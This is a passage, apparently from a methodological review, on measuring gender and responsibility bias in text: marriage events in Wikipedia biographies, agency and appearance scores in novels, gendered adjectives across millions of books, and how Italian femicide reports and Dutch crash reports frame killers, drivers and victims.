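| Comedians | birth, eliminate, wedding, relocate, partner | enjoy, hear, cause, buy, conceive | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Podcasters | land, interview, portray, married, report | direct, ask, provide, continue, bring | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| Dancers | married, marriage, depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break | 0.22 | −0.14 |
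| Artists | paint, exhibit, include, return, teach | start, found, feature, award, begin | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Chefs | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| Musicians | run, record, death, found, contribute | sign, direct, produce, premier, open | −0.41 | −0.19 |

Marriage, divorce or a wedding is among the women's top five events in five of the eight occupations and isn't among the men's top ten in any, which is striking for sections that are supposed to be about work. The "elected" half of the paper's title has less support, because "election" is in the men's top five only for writers, and the detector doesn't record who stood for election. The arrests, war and trials listed for male actors look a lot like events from film plots.

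Sun and Peng also say that men's Personal Life sections contain professional achievements. The evidence is thin, because "award" is in the men's top five only for dancers. Among chefs, birth and divorce are more typical of men's Personal Life sections than women's.

Sun and Peng rank the events but don't print their odds ratios or any confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether divorce is twice or ten times as common in actresses' Career sections as in male actors'. For writers and actors, they do show that the events selected for each gender are among the most frequent 10% for that gender and the most frequent 40% for the other. The lists therefore don't consist of rare words, but readers can infer little from these percentages about the size of the gap.

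Sun and Peng calculated the WEAT scores using Caliskan and colleagues' lists of male and female words. A positive score means that the women's events lie closer to the female words than the men's events do. They also calculated scores for all the words in the sections except very common ones such as "the", and concluded that events reveal bias better than raw text.

The comparison is unfair to raw text because Sun and Peng chose the events for being skewed, while the raw lists include thousands of words that occur in articles about both sexes. A fairer test would compare the most skewed events with the most skewed words. The scores also come from standard embeddings such as GloVe, so they show that words like "wedding" have female associations in general, not how these articles use them. For chefs and musicians, the women's events are closer to the male words.

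### WikiBio and writers from outside the West

*WikiBio* (Stranisci, Damiano and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of the problem of missing roles by counting only events that involve the subject of the article. Three of the researchers annotated 20 biographies of African and African American writers. They marked each mention of the writer as a participant in an event, and each word that evokes such an event. They didn't count "His father's hometown was the village of Bane" as a mention of the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, but they did count the publication of his novel *Sozaboy*.

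They also marked events that someone only intended or that never happened, as when a writer "decided to quit college, but was stopped". In total, they marked 3,290 events in 1,691 sentences. One researcher annotated all of these sentences, and the other two each labelled 200 of them. The first researcher's agreement on events, corrected for chance, was 0.72 with one and 0.86 with the other. Most disagreements about events were over nouns such as "trip".

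Stranisci and colleagues then trained small language models to do the same. The best F-score for finding mentions of the subject was 0.808, from a model trained on the general corpus OntoNotes. The best F-score for events was 0.859, from a model trained on annotated news and some of the WikiBio sentences. Training on WikiBio alone gave only 0.479 because it was too small.

These scores come from the annotated biographies, so they measure how well the models perform on articles about African and African American writers. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for women and men, or for Western writers, and it doesn't include a calibration like Sun and Peng's.

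The models then labelled about 48,000 biographies of writers born since 1808. Stranisci and colleagues call writers "Transnational" if they were born outside the West or belong to an ethnic minority.

| Group | Biographies | Share of biographies | Share of events | Events per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 28,036 | 58% | 62% | 56.1 |
| Western women | 12,413 | 26% | 21% | 43.7 |
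| Transnational men | 5,471 | 11% | 11% | 52.1 |
| Transnational women | 2,470 | 5% | 5% | 50.9 |

Transnational writers account for about the same share of events as of biographies, so they are scarce mainly because few of them have an article. Western women have more articles, but these contain the fewest events.

Stranisci and colleagues compared the groups in pairs to find each group's most typical events. In the comparison with Transnational men, the events typical of Transnational women included "married", "marriage" and "divorced", while the men's included "elected", "imprisoned" and "exile". In the comparison with Western men, marriage was no longer among the events typical of Transnational women, and "activist", "degree" and "award" were near the top of their list. In the comparison with Western women, "married" was typical of the Western women. A study that compared only women with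 men would miss this difference among women. The same comparison linked "moved" to Western women and "migrated" to Transnational women, which could reflect either different lives or different words for the same thing.

The paper does not treat family words carefully enough. "Daughter" and "mother" are typical of articles about Transnational women, and "son" and "father" are typical of articles about Transnational men, so these words mostly reflect the subject's gender. Other words on the women's lists, such as "defeated", "seeded" and "match", seem to come from tennis results. Wikidata, the database that supplied the occupations, probably lists as writers a few athletes whose articles report many matches.

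The later study, *WikiBias*, covers 105,951 writers and again finds that women are mostly associated with marriage and parenthood, though less so when gender and origin are considered together. It also records marriage as a situation in which two people have the roles of husband and wife, which is close to Fillmore's idea of a frame.

### Real lives or editors' choices

Perhaps famous women really do marry and divorce more often than famous men, and the articles simply record it. Sun and Peng's comparison of sections can partly test this. If women only had more marriages, and editors treated everyone's marriages alike, the extra ones would be spread over both sections in the same proportion as men's. An analyst can therefore ask what share of each gender's marriages is in the Career section:

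| Invented counts | Marriages in Career | Marriages in Personal Life | Share in Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Men | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The women in this example have 300 marriages and the men 200, but this difference can't explain why the women's marriages are twice as likely to appear in the Career section. Sun and Peng didn't calculate the share of each group's marriages that appear there. They ranked the events in each section separately, so a higher marriage rate among women could put weddings near the top of the women's lists for both sections.

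Some of the results suggest that events are placed in different sections for women and men. For women writers, three of the top five events in Career sections concern marriage or divorce, compared with none of the top five in Personal Life sections. Missing headings can't explain the difference among actors, because all 933 actors' biographies had both sections.

Their best evidence is how Wikipedia described a single marriage. In 1930 the actress Loretta Young, aged 17, eloped with the actor Grant Withers, aged 26, and the marriage was annulled a year later. Her article covered the marriage under Career, and his covered it under Personal Life. Both articles mentioned that the couple's second film together, *Too Young to Marry*, was just coming out, so the marriage wasn't obviously more relevant to her work than to his. One hand-picked couple proves little, but researchers could easily repeat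 the comparison for every couple where both partners have articles.

Sun and Peng advise editors to move marriages to the Personal Life section. This would make the articles fairer to read, but it would do little for a language model trained on the whole article, because the article would still contain just as many sentences about women marrying.

Other studies test whether Wikipedia mentions women's relationships more often than men's. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), which took its notable people from outside reference lists, found that English articles about women were 4.4 times as likely to mention divorce as those about men. The ratio was between 4.2 and 4.8 in five other languages. Notable women are unlikely to divorce four times as often as notable men, but more of the men may have lived in centuries when divorce was rare, which would inflate the ratio.

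*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) compared the 200 words and phrases most associated with each gender in the opening sections of English Wikipedia biographies. More of the women's terms were about gender, relationships or family, but the difference was significant only for people born before 1900. Among people born later, editors still filled in the "spouse" field of the summary box more often for women. Athletes may explain part of this gap, because they are mostly men and their summary boxes have different fields.

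Occupation also affects which words distinguish women's biographies from men's. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) paired 64,828 articles about living women with articles about men who shared as many of their Wikipedia categories as possible, giving more weight to rare categories. Before matching, "season", "League" and "club" were among the words most typical of men's articles. After matching, these gave way to words such as "himself" and "wife", while "husband" remained typical of women's articles. Most people in these articles who marry have a spouse of the other sex, so "wife" would be more common in men's articles and "husband" in women's even if their marriages got equal attention. Counting marriage events in the matched pairs would show whose marriages get more attention.

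Field and colleagues also controlled for differences in people's lives by comparing articles about the same people in two languages. They took 912 African Americans who, like their matches, had articles in both Spanish and English. The African Americans' Spanish articles were significantly shorter than those of their matches (660 words against 824), but their English articles weren't. Differences in their lives can't explain a gap that appears only in Spanish. The same design would work for the events that biographies describe.

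Outside biographical data can sometimes fully explain a skew. Stranisci and colleagues noticed that "death" and "died" were never typical of Transnational women. These women were born in 1951 on average, and Western men in 1936, so more of the women are probably still alive. Similarly, *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) describes a study of members of the European Parliament in which apparent gender differences in Wikidata were mostly associated with the members' countries.

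Civil registers would be the ideal source to compare with Wikipedia's mentions of marriage. If the registers listed 300 marriages for a group of women and 300 for a similar group of men, and Wikipedia mentioned 240 of the women's and 150 of the men's, the difference would come entirely from what writers chose to mention. Neither Sun and Peng nor Stranisci and colleagues made such a comparison.

Wikidata would be a convenient but poor substitute for the registers. Volunteers maintain it alongside Wikipedia, so the two can share the same gaps. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found women at 0.57 times the level expected under equal representation, and Global South nationalities at 0.27 times. Most entries omitted ethnic group, and Field and colleagues found it for only 3.4% of their articles. WikiBio used the ethnic group field to identify minorities,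 so it probably counted some minority writers born in the West as Western.

Even a perfect register of life events wouldn't show whether Wikipedia's editors or their sources chose what to emphasize. Wagner and colleagues attribute differences in wording to the editors, because editors are supposed to write in their own words. But an editor can reword a newspaper profile and still keep its emphasis on the subject's divorce. Separating the editors' choices from those of their sources would require comparing each article with the sources it cites.

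## Books: grammatical agents and descriptions of appearance

Novelists invent what their characters do and how they look, so a skew in a novel can't be explained as an accurate record of someone's life, as a skew in a Wikipedia biography sometimes can. *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024) measures one such skew, the objectification of women, which it defines as portraying them as objects of visual pleasure. The term "male gaze" comes from the film theorist Laura Mulvey, who argued in 1975 that films often show women from a man's point of view.

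The study covers 79 novels of the 19th and 20th centuries from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Each novel has two scores. The agency score shows whether men are more likely than women to be grammatical agents. The appearance score uses word embeddings to show whether words for women are closer than words for men to words about looks. Few studies apply both a role count and an embedding measure to the same texts, so this one also shows how well the two agree.

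### The agency score

A program first has to find the characters. BookNLP, which works on English fiction, links the names and pronouns that refer to each one. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) uses BookNLP's gender labels, which rely on first names, titles such as "Mr." and pronouns. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies gender from pronouns and gendered words in the characters' names. Gender is relatively easy to identify. In ten of the 79 novels, 98.2% of the gender labels were right, and Toro Isaza and colleagues got 97.4% right in fairy tales.

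A semantic role labeller then marks the stretches of text that fill ARG0 (the agent) and ARG1 (the patient), and the analyst matches these to the characters. Checking only the main noun works for phrases such as "the young woman's father", where it picks out the father, but fails when the main noun is a body part. In "Her eyes followed him", the main noun of ARG0 is "eyes", so the analyst would count nobody as the agent. This problem matters more for novels than for most other texts because novelists often write about eyes, hands and faces.

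Plain descriptions can also distort the agency score. PropBank labels "she" as ARG1 in "She was beautiful", since she isn't doing anything. Unless the analyst excludes the verb "be", each description like this makes women look more like patients, so the score partly measures how often women are described.

The simplest version of an agency score compares the share of each group's roles that are ARG0:

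| Invented novel | ARG0 | ARG1 | Share as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Women | 250 | 250 | 50% |

The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points if the clauses are independent. If women filled only 50 roles instead of 500, the interval would be about −4 to 24 points, so a single novel with few women provides very little evidence about the gap.

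The 98.2% figure covers only gender labels, and the study includes no such check on the role labels. The closest evidence is from the fairy tales, where people checked 188 sentences and found that the software identified the relationship between character and event correctly 87% of the time. If the other 13% were all random swaps of agent and patient, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.4. Novels have longer and more complicated sentences than fairy tales, so their error rate is probably higher.

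The study's list of gendered words also leaves out "I". To the extent that a score depends on the list, it misses the narrator of a first-person novel, who is often the most active character. Leaving out actions such as "I seized her hand" makes the narrator's gender look less active in that novel. A real difference between male and female narrators would then look smaller than it is.

### The appearance score

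The appearance score follows the approach of Caliskan and colleagues' embedding test, with embeddings trained on the novel itself. One novel is very little text for training embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested how much embeddings change when the text changes slightly. They trained new embeddings on each of 50 random samples of documents from the same collection, with some documents repeated and others missing. One collection contained 9,729 opinions from a US appeals court, or about 20 million words. They list the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in seven of the runs, and no word is on all seven lists. A reader could infer from one run that the judges associated pregnancy with viability and abortion, and from another that they associated it with incarceration and birthdays.

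A 100,000-word novel is 1/200 the length of that collection. Results can differ even when the text stays the same. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) compared three sets of embeddings trained on the same *New York Times* arts articles from different random starting numbers. On average, two sets shared only four of the ten words closest to "international".

An appearance score should be steadier than a list of neighbours because it averages over many words. Antoniak and Mimno also found that averaging over many samples gave reliable results in every case they tested, and an analyst could do the same with a novel by resampling its chapters. But their smallest collections had about half a million words, and they dropped every word that occurred fewer than 20 times. Many novels probably use "handsome" less often than that, and resampling the chapters adds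 no new evidence about the word.

Word frequency could also distort the score, as it did in the experiments with "he" and "she" in Wikipedia. Novels differ a lot in how often they mention women, so some of the variation in their appearance scores may have nothing to do with looks.

### Male and female perspectives

*Reflecting the Male Gaze* reports that novels written from a male perspective systematically objectify women, while those written from a female perspective show no statistically significant objectification of either gender.

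The study didn't test male authors directly against female authors, so we can't conclude that their novels differ. Suppose the gap in agency is 6 points in men's novels and 3 points in women's, each with a margin of error of 4. Only the men's gap is significant, but the difference between the gaps is 3 points with a margin of about 5.7, which could easily be chance. A novel's perspective can mean the author's or the narrator's, and these need not match. For example, Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, but its main narrators are all men.

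Stuhler directly compared men's and women's agency in 87,531 works of fiction from US university libraries. He counted clauses in which a man does something to a woman or a woman does something to a man, including thoughts and feelings such as "A loves B". In a passive clause such as "B is kissed by A", the agent is still A. To focus on important characters, Stuhler kept only the 568,302 relationships with at least five such actions. In Virginia Woolf's *The Years*, for example, Eleanor is the agent in eight of the ten actions between her and her brother Martin.

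Overall, men performed 53.6% of the actions between men and women. Male characters tend to be more central to the plot, but this explains less than a fifth of the gap. Giving more weight to verbs that convey more agency made little difference. This is consistent with the film lexicon's scores, which closely resemble a simple count of who acts.

Both male and female authors gave men more agency. The gap was larger in men's books, around three times as large in some periods. A difference of 1.7 percentage points remained after Stuhler controlled for the characters' importance. This supports the contrast in the 79 novels, but women's novels probably also favour male agents slightly, and a few dozen books are too few to show it.

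### Whether the two scores agree

Across the 79 novels, the correlation between the agency score and the appearance score is 0.104, which means that novels in which most grammatical agents are men are hardly more likely than others to associate women with their looks. With so few novels, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.12 to 0.32, so the data are consistent with no relationship.

Some of the disagreement must come from noise. Random errors in either score weaken the correlation between them:

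Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between novels that isn't random error. If it were 0.8 for agency and 0.5 for appearance, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.32, which is just inside the interval. A moderate relationship is therefore still possible, but a very strong one is possible only if the scores are extremely unreliable. Resampling the chapters of each novel would show how reliable they are. Noise affects the results by perspective less, because random errors partly cancel out when averaged over many novels.

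The scores also measure different things, as some invented sentences show:

| Sentence | Agent and patient | Words about looks |
|---|---|---|
| He dragged her from the carriage. | Man acts on woman | None |
| The beautiful girl shot the guard. | Woman acts on guard | "Beautiful" |
| Her lovely face delighted him. | Her face acts on man | "Lovely" |
| She knew that he was handsome. | Woman is the agent of "knew" | "Handsome" |

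A novel full of sentences like the first one in the table would show a large agency gap and no difference in appearance. A thriller about glamorous women with guns could show the reverse. An embedding program that uses nearby words could associate "handsome" with both "she" and "he" in the table's last sentence, although the word describes only the man.

If objectification means that a text makes women both passive and decorative, a novel must score high on both measures to count as objectifying. Averaging the scores would hide which trait is present. Neither score captures pleasure in looking, which is central to Mulvey's idea. For example, a doctor's notes on a patient's skin and a suitor's praise of it both mention her appearance. The study also has no reader ratings of objectification to compare with the scores.

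### Adjectives and verbs in 3.5 million books

Researchers can use grammar instead of embeddings to find the words that describe women and men. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, with counts from 3.5 million digitised books containing about 11 billion words. A parser had already linked each adjective to its noun and each verb to its subject and object. In "He knew the lovely queen", for example, "lovely" is linked to "queen" and not to "he", even though both are nearby. The study used 37 million pairs of a gendered noun and an adjective, 41 million of a subject and a verb, and 14 million of an object and a verb.

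Their model estimates how likely a noun is to attract a particular word. It starts from how common the word is overall, then adds an adjustment for each of three features of the noun:

p(word | noun, sentiment) ∝ exp(baseline + noun type + gender + number)

"Stewardesses", for example, has the noun type STEWARD, female gender and plural number. If both stewards and stewardesses are often called "uniformed", the model can attribute the description to the job. If only one sex is often called "lovely", the model attributes the description to gender. A hypothetical gender adjustment of 1.1 would multiply the word's weight by exp(1.1), or about 3.

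The adjustments also depend on whether the word is positive, negative or neutral. The books aren't labelled for sentiment, so the model infers it as a latent variable, guided by a sentiment dictionary. A word such as "fair" can therefore count as praise in one phrase and as a neutral description of colouring in another. Without sentiment and the other refinements, the model would rank words exactly as pointwise mutual information does.

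The table shows some of the words that the model found most typical of each gender:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | beautiful, lovely, chaste | brave, rational, loyal |
| Negative adjectives | hysterical, unmarried, ugly | violent, stupid, brutal |
| Positive verbs, as subject | smile, dance, giggle | protect, rescue, win |
| Negative verbs, as subject | weep, scream, gossip | fight, murder, kill |
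| Positive verbs, as object | marry, woo, kiss | praise, thank, honor |
| Negative verbs, as object | insult, frighten, rape | defeat, bribe, depose |

To test the patterns, Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 most distinctive adjectives for each gender and sentiment and sorted them by meaning. The adjectives for women were significantly more often about bodies and emotions, and the positive ones for men were more often about behaviour. Overall, the books weren't more negative about either gender, so a study that measured only sentiment would have missed most of these differences.

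A study limited to agents and patients would miss it too. "Beautiful" and "rational" don't assign anyone a role in an event, and everyone in the last two rows of the table would count as a patient, although being wooed is very different from being deposed. Women were also the subjects of more verbs about the body than men were. For objects, however, none of the differences between broad kinds of verb was significant, so despite the striking contrast between "woo" and "depose", the statistical support for a general pattern is weaker than for adjectives.

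Adding verb meanings to a role count shows what kinds of actions women and men take part in. Toro Isaza and colleagues sorted the verbs in 278 fairy tales into 97 classes, such as "domestic" and "harming", and compared women and men separately as agents and as patients. Stuhler found that men led in physical actions by as much as 19 percentage points in the mid-19th century, while women were about equal to men, or slightly ahead, in emotions. But neither approach would count "a lovely girl" unless she also did something.

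The word lists contain some obvious mistakes. They include "exclaim", "weep" and "scream" among the verbs that have women as their objects. The parser probably misread sentences such as "'Never!' exclaimed the girl", where the speaker comes after the verb. Novels contain many such sentences, and a role labeller that made the same mistake would label speakers as patients. "Maternal" appears among the neutral adjectives for men, presumably because of phrases such as "maternal uncle".

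### Comparisons with human judgments

Hoyle and colleagues compared their adjectives with older studies in which people judged whether words were stereotypically male or female. For 63 adjectives with a simple male or female label, the correlation was 0.59. For a longer list of 300 adjectives with graded ratings, it was only 0.33. The model's gender matched the human ratings for 64% of the words on that list, compared with about half for guessing.

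People judged "effeminate" to be a very feminine word, but in the books it described only men, because people don't normally call a woman effeminate. A word can therefore be part of a stereotype about women without ever describing a woman. The comparison shows that the model finds familiar stereotypes, but the judges rated isolated words rather than passages from the books. The books also mix genres and periods, so part of the difference may come from histories of kings and part from romances.

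For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each of 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline". For 53% of the attributes, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others.

They then trained a language model to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings not used in training. They applied the model to 100 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg. Descriptions of male characters sounded more male and those of female characters more female, by similar amounts. Male authors described men in less feminine terms than female authors did, with predicted ratings of 4.06 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the ratings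 reflect how Americans read today rather than how Victorians did.

This adds information that an appearance score misses. A novel could describe men's and women's looks equally often, and so score near zero, yet describe only men as broad-shouldered and only women as slender-waisted.

### Books in training data

Most developers of language models consider large collections of books essential, partly because books provide long, complex text, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). But most books are still in copyright, so open training collections rely heavily on old ones. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a public corpus that includes selected books from Project Gutenberg, books from the Library of Congress and pre-1929 books digitised for HathiTrust's member libraries. They trained two models, both named Comma,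 on a filtered version of the corpus.

Meta's early Llama models were also trained on Project Gutenberg. Meta hasn't published the training data for Llama 3.1, but in *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that Llama 3 models were trained on some of the same books. They gave Llama 3 the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and let it continue from its own output, 30 tokens at a time. It reproduced nearly the whole book. Two books added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended scored very low, and so did two obscure older books, which may or may not have been in that data.

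The 79 novels come from a source that developers are known to use, so models have very probably learned from the famous ones. There is no comparable evidence that models learned from every one of the 79, or from all 3.5 million books behind the adjective study. Stuhler's collection comes from HathiTrust, so its older books probably overlap with the Common Pile. An open corpus that stops at 1929 leaves out the years around 1990, when the gap between male and female agency was narrowest.

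A model also doesn't learn equally from every book. In a larger test of 32 books, Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and how well a version of Llama 3.1 could reproduce it, probably because popular books have more copies online. A study that counts each novel once gives *Alice* the same weight as a little-known romance, but a model may have been trained on *Alice* hundreds of times. An analyst estimating what a model could learn about women from novels would need to weight each book by its number of copies in the training corpus.

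## News reports: who is shown as responsible for violence

Unlike novelists, reporters can't change the events they describe, but they do choose the words. If a man has killed his wife, a newspaper can refer to the killing in several ways:

| Wording | Frame | Roles expressed | Roles left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| He killed her | Killing | Killer, Victim | None |
| She was killed | Killing | Victim | Killer |
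| The murder | Killing | None | Killer, Victim |
| She died | Death | Protagonist (the person who dies) | Explanation |
| She was found dead | Dead_or_alive | Protagonist | Explanation |
| The tragedy | Catastrophe | None | Everyone involved |

"She died" hides the killer more thoroughly than "she was killed". FrameNet's annotators would mark the Killer as missing in "she was killed" but not in "she died", because the Death frame has a role for an explanation but none for a killer. "The tragedy" does not specify a killing at all, since the phrase could also refer to a flood.

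Counting empty Killer roles would therefore miss some of the wordings that best hide the killer. To find them, an analyst has to know from another source that someone killed the woman, because "she died" could also describe a death from a heart attack.

### Articles linked to events

Minnema, Ruggiero and colleagues (2022), in *Responsibility Framing under the Magnifying Lens of NLP*, studied Italian reports of femicide, the killing of a woman for reasons connected with her gender, and Dutch and Flemish reports of road crashes. Their collections link each article to a record of the event it reports. The researchers expected reporters to play down the more powerful party, the male killer or the driver.

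Others had already found this pattern by hand. The linguists Erica Pinelli and Chiara Zanchi read a small set of Italian femicide reports and found that wording that plays down the killer's role was very common. *Framing systemic traffic violence* (2020) examined 368 crash reports in local Dutch newspapers and found that they often put the cyclist or pedestrian in the foreground and the driver in the background. With a parser, researchers can check thousands of articles.

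The femicide collection, from Italy's public broadcaster RAI, contains 2,734 articles from 31 news sources and about thirty facts on each case, such as the weapon, the motive and the court's ruling. The number of cases is unclear. Minnema and colleagues count 937 femicides between January 2015 and November 2017, which is over 300 a year, but they report that Italy had only 315 intentional killings of any kind in 2019. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) gives a more plausible count for the same collection of 582 femicides from 2012 to 2017, with articles for only 178 of them. The percentages below are shares of mentions, not cases, so they don't depend on this count.

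The crash reports come from a website where 297 volunteers had collected 9,424 reports of 8,038 crashes. Minnema and colleagues kept the crashes in which a vehicle injured or killed a pedestrian or cyclist and nobody inside a vehicle was hurt. Neither study checks whether any language model was trained on these articles.

### LOME in Italian and Dutch

The researchers labelled the articles with LOME, a parser that had learned frames from FrameNet's English sentences. It runs on top of a language model trained on web text in 100 languages, so it can label Italian and Dutch without any labelled examples in those languages. It does this much less well than in English:

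| F1 on words that people had labelled | English | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Roles | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Minnema and colleagues couldn't explain the poor Dutch scores. The test may be part of the problem, since the two people who labelled the Dutch sentences chose the same frame only about half the time.

Adding Italian sentences to LOME's training data raised its Italian frame score to 0.74 (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2021, *Frame Semantics for Social NLP in Italian*). However, the retrained parser did worse than the English-trained version on real femicide articles. One of the researchers compared the two versions on 150 labels where they disagreed, without knowing which version had produced which label. The English-trained version was better in 51% of cases and the retrained one in 12%. They were equally good in another 12%, and both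 were wrong in the rest. The retrained parser often missed words that evoke a frame, probably because each of its Italian training sentences had only one labelled word. The researchers therefore used the English-trained version for both languages.

### The SocioFillmore tool

*SocioFillmore* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that turns these labels into counts. The user first chooses the frames that could describe the event. For femicides, the researchers chose 15, including Killing, Death, Event and Emotion_directed, which covers feelings such as rage and grief.

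LOME labels the frames and roles, and spaCy analyses the grammar of each sentence. A set of rules then classifies the construction of every mention as active ("the man killed her"), passive ("she was killed"), intransitive ("she died"), impersonal ("it happened") or nonverbal, meaning that a noun or adjective evokes the frame ("the murder").

Because each article has an event record, the user can filter by facts the article may not mention, such as the victim's nationality or the number of days since the killing. The tool then shows totals or a random sample of matching sentences. A simpler mode suggests frames from keywords, for people who don't know FrameNet.

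Researchers have also used the tool on Italian headlines about migration, where the word "waves" suggests a mass of migrants rather than individual people. Two of these researchers later used frames to analyse incel forums. Minnema and colleagues say that the tool does not rate perspectives as good or bad, and they warn users about its errors.

### How often killers and drivers appear

The 2021 study covered a tenth of the femicide cases. Of all mentions of the Killing frame, 60% had a Victim and only 33% had a Killer. The 2022 study of femicides and crashes breaks the figures down by construction. Its crash figures are for Cause_harm, the frame for injuring someone:

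| Frame and construction | Example | Killer or other agent expressed | Victim expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing, active | The man killed his wife | 71% | 87% |
| Killing, nonverbal | The murder | 20% | 40% |
| Cause_harm, passive | Girl on bike hit by car | 14% | 100% |
| Cause_harm, nonverbal | Injured cyclist | 0% | 100% |

Nouns and adjectives made up 53% of the Killing mentions, active verbs 24% and passives 15%. The Killer role was filled in 20% of nonverbal mentions, but even that overstates how often they identified the killer, because in half of those cases the same word both evoked the frame and filled the role. For example, in a headline about an apology by "the killer", that label fills the role but gives no other information about him.

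Only 4% of the Cause_harm mentions in the crash reports were active verbs. When an Agent appeared, it could be a car instead of a driver, as when a cyclist is "hit by a car". Counting Agents would include such a sentence among those that name someone responsible, although the cyclist is the only person mentioned.

Parser mistakes make some of these figures unreliable. The Dutch phrase "gewond geraakt" means "got injured", but "geraakt" can also mean "hit", and LOME often labelled it as a separate act of harm. "Geraakt" accounts for 26% of the Cause_harm mentions. If all of these mentions were mistakes and had no Agent, the true figure for passives would be about 30% instead of 14%.

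The LOME parser found only about half of the role text in the Italian test sentences, so reporters probably mention the killer more than 33% of the time. Comparing Killers with Victims is only somewhat more reliable, because it may miss Killers more often than Victims, as did the language models that Garat and colleagues tested.

In the SocioFillmore paper, 60% is the share of mentions that include a Victim. The paper describes these mentions as wordings that emphasize the victim over the killer, and interprets them as a bias towards reporting killings as if nobody were responsible. This overinterprets the figure, which also counts sentences like "He killed her" that mention the killer. The 33% for Killers is better evidence of such a bias.

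### How readers see the sentences

In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) asked readers about 400 sentences from the RAI articles. They drew equal numbers from each combination of frame and construction, and equal numbers from headlines and body text. The 240 participants, 153 of them women, were mostly students at Italian universities. Their average age was 23, and each received five euros.

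Each participant answered one of three questions about 50 sentences:

- Focus: does the sentence draw attention to the murderer, the victim, an object such as a weapon, or an idea or emotion such as jealousy?
- Cause: does it describe the death as caused by a person, an object, an emotion, or nothing at all?
- Blame: does it accuse the murderer, the victim, an object, an emotion, or no one?

Ten people answered each question for each sentence. They rated every possible answer from 0 to 5, so a sentence could score highly for both murderer and victim. The researchers discarded responses that looked careless, such as those from people who finished all 50 sentences in under six minutes.

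The paper breaks down only the focus ratings by frame and construction:

| Frame and construction | Focus on murderer | Focus on victim |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, active | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| Killing, passive | 1.95 | 3.43 |
| Killing, nonverbal | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Death, intransitive | 1.87 | 3.92 |
| Death, nonverbal | 0.97 | 3.25 |
| Dead_or_alive, intransitive | 1.98 | 3.53 |
| Dead_or_alive, nonverbal | 1.20 | 3.39 |
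| Catastrophe, nonverbal | 1.32 | 2.71 |
| Event, impersonal | 1.17 | 2.20 |
| Event, nonverbal | 1.43 | 1.50 |

Passive sentences score half as high as active ones for focus on the murderer. Sentences like "she was killed" score almost the same as sentences like "she died", although only the first kind means that somebody killed her. An analyst who counted only frames would group active and passive sentences together and miss the largest difference in the table.

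These were real sentences, so they differed in more than grammar. An active sentence may also mention twenty stab wounds, which would draw attention to the murderer in any grammatical construction. Chiara Meluzzi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by writing their own reports, and they also found that the construction affects how responsible the killer seems.

The evidence on blame is more limited because the paper doesn't show how blame varied by construction. Across all the sentences, the average rating was 2.35 for blame on the murderer, 1.36 for blame on no one and 0.49 for blame on the victim, so readers seldom thought that a sentence accused the victim.

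The ratings also measure what the sentences express, not what readers think of the killer. Participants read that every sentence came from a report of a man killing a woman, and were asked to consider only what it explicitly expressed. Someone could give "she was killed" a low score for blame and still hold the killer fully responsible. The instructions also included a sample answer for a passive sentence, with focus scores of 5 for the victim and 3 for the murderer. This may have nudged participants towards the pattern in the table.

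The researchers then trained models on three quarters of the sentences and tested how well they predicted the ratings of the rest. BERTino, a small Italian language model, did best, explaining 45% of the variation in the ratings on average. It explained 61% for blame on the murderer but only 24% for blame on the victim.

They also tried much simpler models, in which frames predicted blame on the murderer less well than words did. A model that only counted words explained 49% of the variation, one that counted frames and roles explained 30%, and one that combined the two explained 36%. Words such as "uccide" ("kills") and "moglie" ("wife") are good clues by themselves, and the parser makes mistakes. The models had only about 300 training sentences, so the gap might shrink in a larger study. The roles still carried some information, since the presence of a Killer role was the combined model's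 strongest sign that readers would see the sentence as blaming the murderer.

### Sources and targets in Swiss newspapers

The femicide articles all describe men killing women, so they can't show how often newspapers put women and men in each role. *Gender-tailored Semantic Role Profiling for German* (Klenner, Göhring and colleagues, 2023) studies this in three Swiss newspapers from 2004 to 2014. Instead of FrameNet, it uses a list of verbs that express a good or bad relationship. Each verb has a source, who acts, and a target, whom the act affects. In "He offended her", the man is the source of something negative and the woman is its target.

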